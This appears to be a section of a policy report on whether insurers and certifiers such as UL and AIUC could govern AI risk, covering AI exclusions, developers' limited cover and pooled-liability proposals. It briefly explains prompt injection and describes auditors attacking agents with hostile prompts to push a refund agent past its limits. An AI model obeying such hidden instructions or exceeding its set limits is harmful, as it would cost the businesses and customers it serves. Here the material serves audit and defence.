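According to LawAI, a legal research group, insurers end up acting as private regulators because reducing risk lets them offer cheaper policies and win customers. Once they have sold a policy, preventing accidents also saves them money. Car insurers have paid for safety training and devices that record how people drive. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes American insurers' efforts to make cars themselves safer.

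An insurer loses money if it overlooks a danger, whereas an evaluator paid by the developer may lose money by reporting one. But the insurer has a financial interest only in the losses its policy covers.

### Underwriters Laboratories

In 1893, insurers had the engineer William Henry Merrill inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. Electric lighting was new, and insurers were paying for the fires it caused. The next year, with their backing, Merrill opened the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). UL wrote standards for products such as wires and fire doors, tested samples and let manufacturers label the products that passed. Its inspectors also visited factories to check that the products being sold still matched the samples.

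Insurers and local electrical inspectors came to expect UL's label, and a manufacturer without one had trouble selling, even though UL had no legal power to ban anything. Manufacturers paid for the tests, which created a conflict of interest, but the insurers who relied on the label lost money if it was wrong.

This worked because fires were frequent and their costs were easy to measure. If a standard let through bad wiring, insurers could see the mistake in their claims and press for a better standard. UL could also repeat fire tests on doors in its laboratory as often as needed. An AI agent that gives customers wrong refunds resembles faulty wiring in that it causes many small losses that insurers can count. But insurers would have no earlier claims to learn from for a pandemic that began with a chatbot's advice, and nobody can safely stage one as a test.

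### AIUC and its standard for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines a safety standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. It is trying to do for AI agents what UL did for electrical goods. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann.

Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security and reliability, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The controls address dangers that older certifications miss, such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to hijack an agent that reads it.

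To prepare a client for certification, AIUC helps it fix gaps in its controls and then attacks the agent in a series of technical tests, according to Schellman, the audit firm whose chief executive criticised the White House accord. Schellman reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. Sensiba, another audit firm, says auditors also review the agent's code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of hostile prompts. A company that already manages its AI systematically may need only 5 to 10 weeks, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*.

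AIUC submitted its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation. The submission gives the example of a bank using an AI agent that can issue refunds. The bank limits which payment tools the agent can use and how much it can pay out, and logs every action. An assessor then tries to make the agent exceed those limits. The test report records what would count as a pass, what failed, whether the fix worked when retested, and which changes would require another test. AIUC stresses that the bank decides whether to use the agent, so the assessor only advises.

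AIUC helps clients prepare for tests that it then runs itself, which gives it a reason to judge the results favorably. Schellman's separate review partly offsets this. AIUC would have a strong incentive to test strictly if it had to pay for the agents' mistakes, but traditional insurers back its policies, so the strength of that incentive depends on how AIUC and the insurers split the cost of claims.

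In February 2026, AIUC's chief executive discussed its insurance policy for ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), the policy covers financial loss from leaked data and from hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. These are ordinary business losses, much closer to the fires that UL's testing is meant to prevent than to the catastrophes that METR and SecureBio study.

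AIUC-1 includes controls on catastrophic misuse, but according to CompliancePoint's summary, a company has to "implement or document" guardrails. This seems to let a business that builds on someone else's model describe the developer's safeguards without testing them. AIUC points out that testing a model alone can't show whether a business has set up its agent safely. Testing the agent alone also can't show whether the model is safe, because a well-controlled refund agent may run on a model that would help a different customer make a pathogen.

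No frontier developer has publicly reported that a release depended on AIUC-1 or on any insurer's approval. Insurers could still influence developers indirectly. If businesses couldn't insure agents built on a particular model, many would switch to another, and the developer would lose revenue. That pressure might make models more reliable and better at protecting data, but an insurer covering a shop has little reason to ask about a model's knowledge of virology.

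### Insurers exclude AI from ordinary policies

Most businesses have never bought insurance specifically for AI. Their general policies covered AI mistakes because nothing in the wording excluded them. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it to "silent cyber" twenty years ago, when insurers discovered they were covering hacking losses they had never priced.

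Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. In 2025, Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors or professional mistakes. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes the standard general liability forms that most American insurers use, issued three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and certain other harms "arising out of" such AI. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition of generative AI covers any system trained on data that can create content or responses.

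Suppose a restaurant uses a chatbot to translate its menu, the translation omits peanuts, and a customer has an allergic reaction. The restaurant's insurer would probably have covered the same mistake by a human translator. Under the new wording, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI and refuse to pay. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal (2026) in July that no leading court case had yet shown how far such exclusions reach.

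By then, insurers were filing more requests with state regulators to use the forms, but Joe Lam, who helped write them, didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies. Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to sell insurers evidence about AI risk, told Hinton (2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*) that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it. The exclusions are still optional, and Jones Day (2026) notes that a company's cyber or directors' policy may cover some AI losses that its general policy doesn't.

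An insurer that excludes all AI has no reason to find out which AI is safe, so exclusions reduce the demand for evaluation at first. They may increase it later. A business that discovers it has lost cover may buy a separate AI policy, and whoever sells that policy has to study the risk. Hacking exclusions led to a large cyber insurance market this way. But many cyber insurers began insisting on basic protections, such as a second login step, only after ransomware had cost them heavily. Society can tolerate that delay with ransomware, but AI insurers that wait for a catastrophe before requiring precautions would be too late to help prevent the first one.

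Insurers have a good reason to be nervous about AI, because many clients may suffer the same failure at once. Suppose an insurer sells $1 million of cover to 10,000 businesses, and each has a 1 percent chance of a full claim in a given year. The expected cost is

10,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $100 million

If the failures are independent, the insurer will almost never pay more than $150 million in a year. But suppose every business uses the same model, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that a single flaw hits them all. The expected annual cost is still $100 million, but the insurer would have to pay $10 billion in a year when the flaw hits. Diversification normally protects insurers, but it doesn't reduce this shared risk.

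### What frontier companies have disclosed

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have far less cover than they might need. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that people familiar with OpenAI's policy put its cover for emerging AI risks at up to $300 million, though another person said the figure was much lower. All agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses from the lawsuits OpenAI faced. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, an insurance broker, said the industry didn't yet have enough capacity to insure companies that provide models.

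EconoFact, citing a 2025 Financial Times report, adds that some AI companies have considered "self-insuring" by setting aside investors' money. Anthropic reportedly used some of its own funds for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for the settlement, and that the company has also promised to cover some other parties' losses without a limit. The settlement, which involved books rather than a disaster, was five times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's insurance cover.

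In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for a catastrophic AI-related incident (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It added that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

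Companies list every danger they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that a disaster is likely. It is better evidence about the insurance market, because a company about to sell shares would rather tell investors that it has enough cover. Anthropic also said that it may delay, restrict or abandon a release if evaluations or monitoring show a need for more testing, which it would do largely at its own expense.

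| | Business using an AI agent | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Typical loss | A wrong answer, a bad payment or leaked data | A very large lawsuit, or harm to many people at once |
| Claims history | Short but growing | Lawsuits, but no catastrophe |
| Cover | Shrinking in general policies; some specialist policies | Much less than the possible losses |
| What the insurer needs tested | The agent as the business has set it up | The model, its safeguards and the company |
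| Influence on releases | Indirect, through customers | None publicly known |

### An illustration of capped cover

The following numbers are invented. A developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss. The expected loss is

1/1,000 × $100 billion = $100 million a year

An insurer sells the developer a policy that pays at most $1 billion. Its expected payout is

1/1,000 × $1 billion = $1 million a year

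The real premium would be higher because the insurer has expenses and wants a margin for uncertainty, but it is pricing only 1 percent of the total risk.

Now suppose that an audit at AAL-2, the second of the four proposed assurance levels, would lead the developer to fix a problem and halve the chance of disaster. The audit costs about $1 million and would reduce the expected harm to society by $50 million a year, but it would save the insurer only $500,000 a year. If the policy lasts a year and the developer can then switch insurers, the insurer would lose money by commissioning the audit.

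The insurer could make the developer pay for the audit, but a rival might offer the same policy without that condition. The developer has some reason to agree anyway, because it is liable for losses above the cap, but that incentive covers only losses it can pay. If it could raise $20 billion toward those losses, victims or taxpayers would bear the remaining $79 billion.

Nobody can measure the 1-in-1,000 figure, either. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the fair premium would be a tenth as much, and no current evaluation can tell the two apart. SecureBio can report how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but an insurer would need to know how many deaths a lower refusal rate is likely to cause. Insurers may therefore become useful gatekeepers for routine failures long before they can judge extreme risks. A developer could nominally be fully insured even though nobody had looked closely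 at the worst case.

### Making insurers care about larger losses

Under strict liability, a developer has to pay for the harm its model causes even if it took reasonable care. Because victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, insurers would expect more claims and have more reason to investigate. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) favours targeted reforms that could treat demonstrably safer technologies, such as future self-driving cars, more leniently.

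The main objection is that no liability rule can make a company pay money it doesn't have. In the example, strict liability might make it easier to win a claim, but $79 billion would still go unpaid. Weil has separately proposed punitive damages, an extra penalty on top of compensation, for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of catastrophe. The developer would then pay for part of the extreme risk while it still had money. But a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and some states, including California, forbid insurers to cover punitive damages, so the penalty there would motivate the developer but not its insurer. A law that shielded approved companies from lawsuits would weaken the incentives of both developers and insurers.

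Governments could require developers to carry a minimum amount of insurance, as most American states do for drivers. This would stop careless companies from saving money by going uninsured. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a research memo, argues that insurance would improve incentives where AI companies have little capital to lose. It also identifies gaps that a mandate would leave, including harm too large for anyone to pay for and shocks that hit many policyholders at once.

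A mandate would also give insurers a great deal of power before they knew enough to use it well. If the required coverage were high, all insurers might decline to provide it, and the law would in effect become a ban that no legislature had debated. If it were low, developers could choose the insurer that scrutinized them least.

Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower version, in which governments buying frontier AI would require developers to have explicit cover for AI risks. They also want regulators to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI. Some of them work at AIUC and at UL Solutions, the commercial successor to Merrill's laboratory, and both companies could gain business from these proposals. The insurance requirement would affect only companies that want government contracts, but most frontier developers do. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI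 Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, also wants the government to help the market develop, but mainly so that insurance speeds up the use of AI. An insurer with that goal would be reluctant to refuse cover.

**Pooled or state-backed cover.** Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s, when insurers wouldn't cover the worst accident a reactor might have. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy private insurance and provided government cover above it. Today each large plant must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, operators across the industry contribute up to about $166 million for every reactor they run, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate victims for any further losses.

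Companies that may have to pay for one another's accidents have a reason to monitor one another's safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects and grades their plants, and the industry's mutual insurer has used the grades in setting premiums. Frontier AI companies could create a similar insurance pool and have it hire the evaluators.

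But about 95 American reactors share the cost of the nuclear pool. Five AI developers would each have to risk $3.2 billion to raise the same $16 billion, and that sum would still cover less than a sixth of the loss in the example. They would also have to show their most valuable secrets to a body run jointly with their competitors. And a pool of a few dominant companies could set terms that kept new rivals out. According to the Carnegie Endowment, American states began supervising insurance prices partly because groups of insurers seemed to be fixing them.

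The stronger objection is that limiting liability subsidises the risk. A developer that knows the public will pay for losses above $16 billion has less reason to prevent them. The nuclear industry counters this with licensing as well as insurance. An operator needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can order a reactor to shut down.
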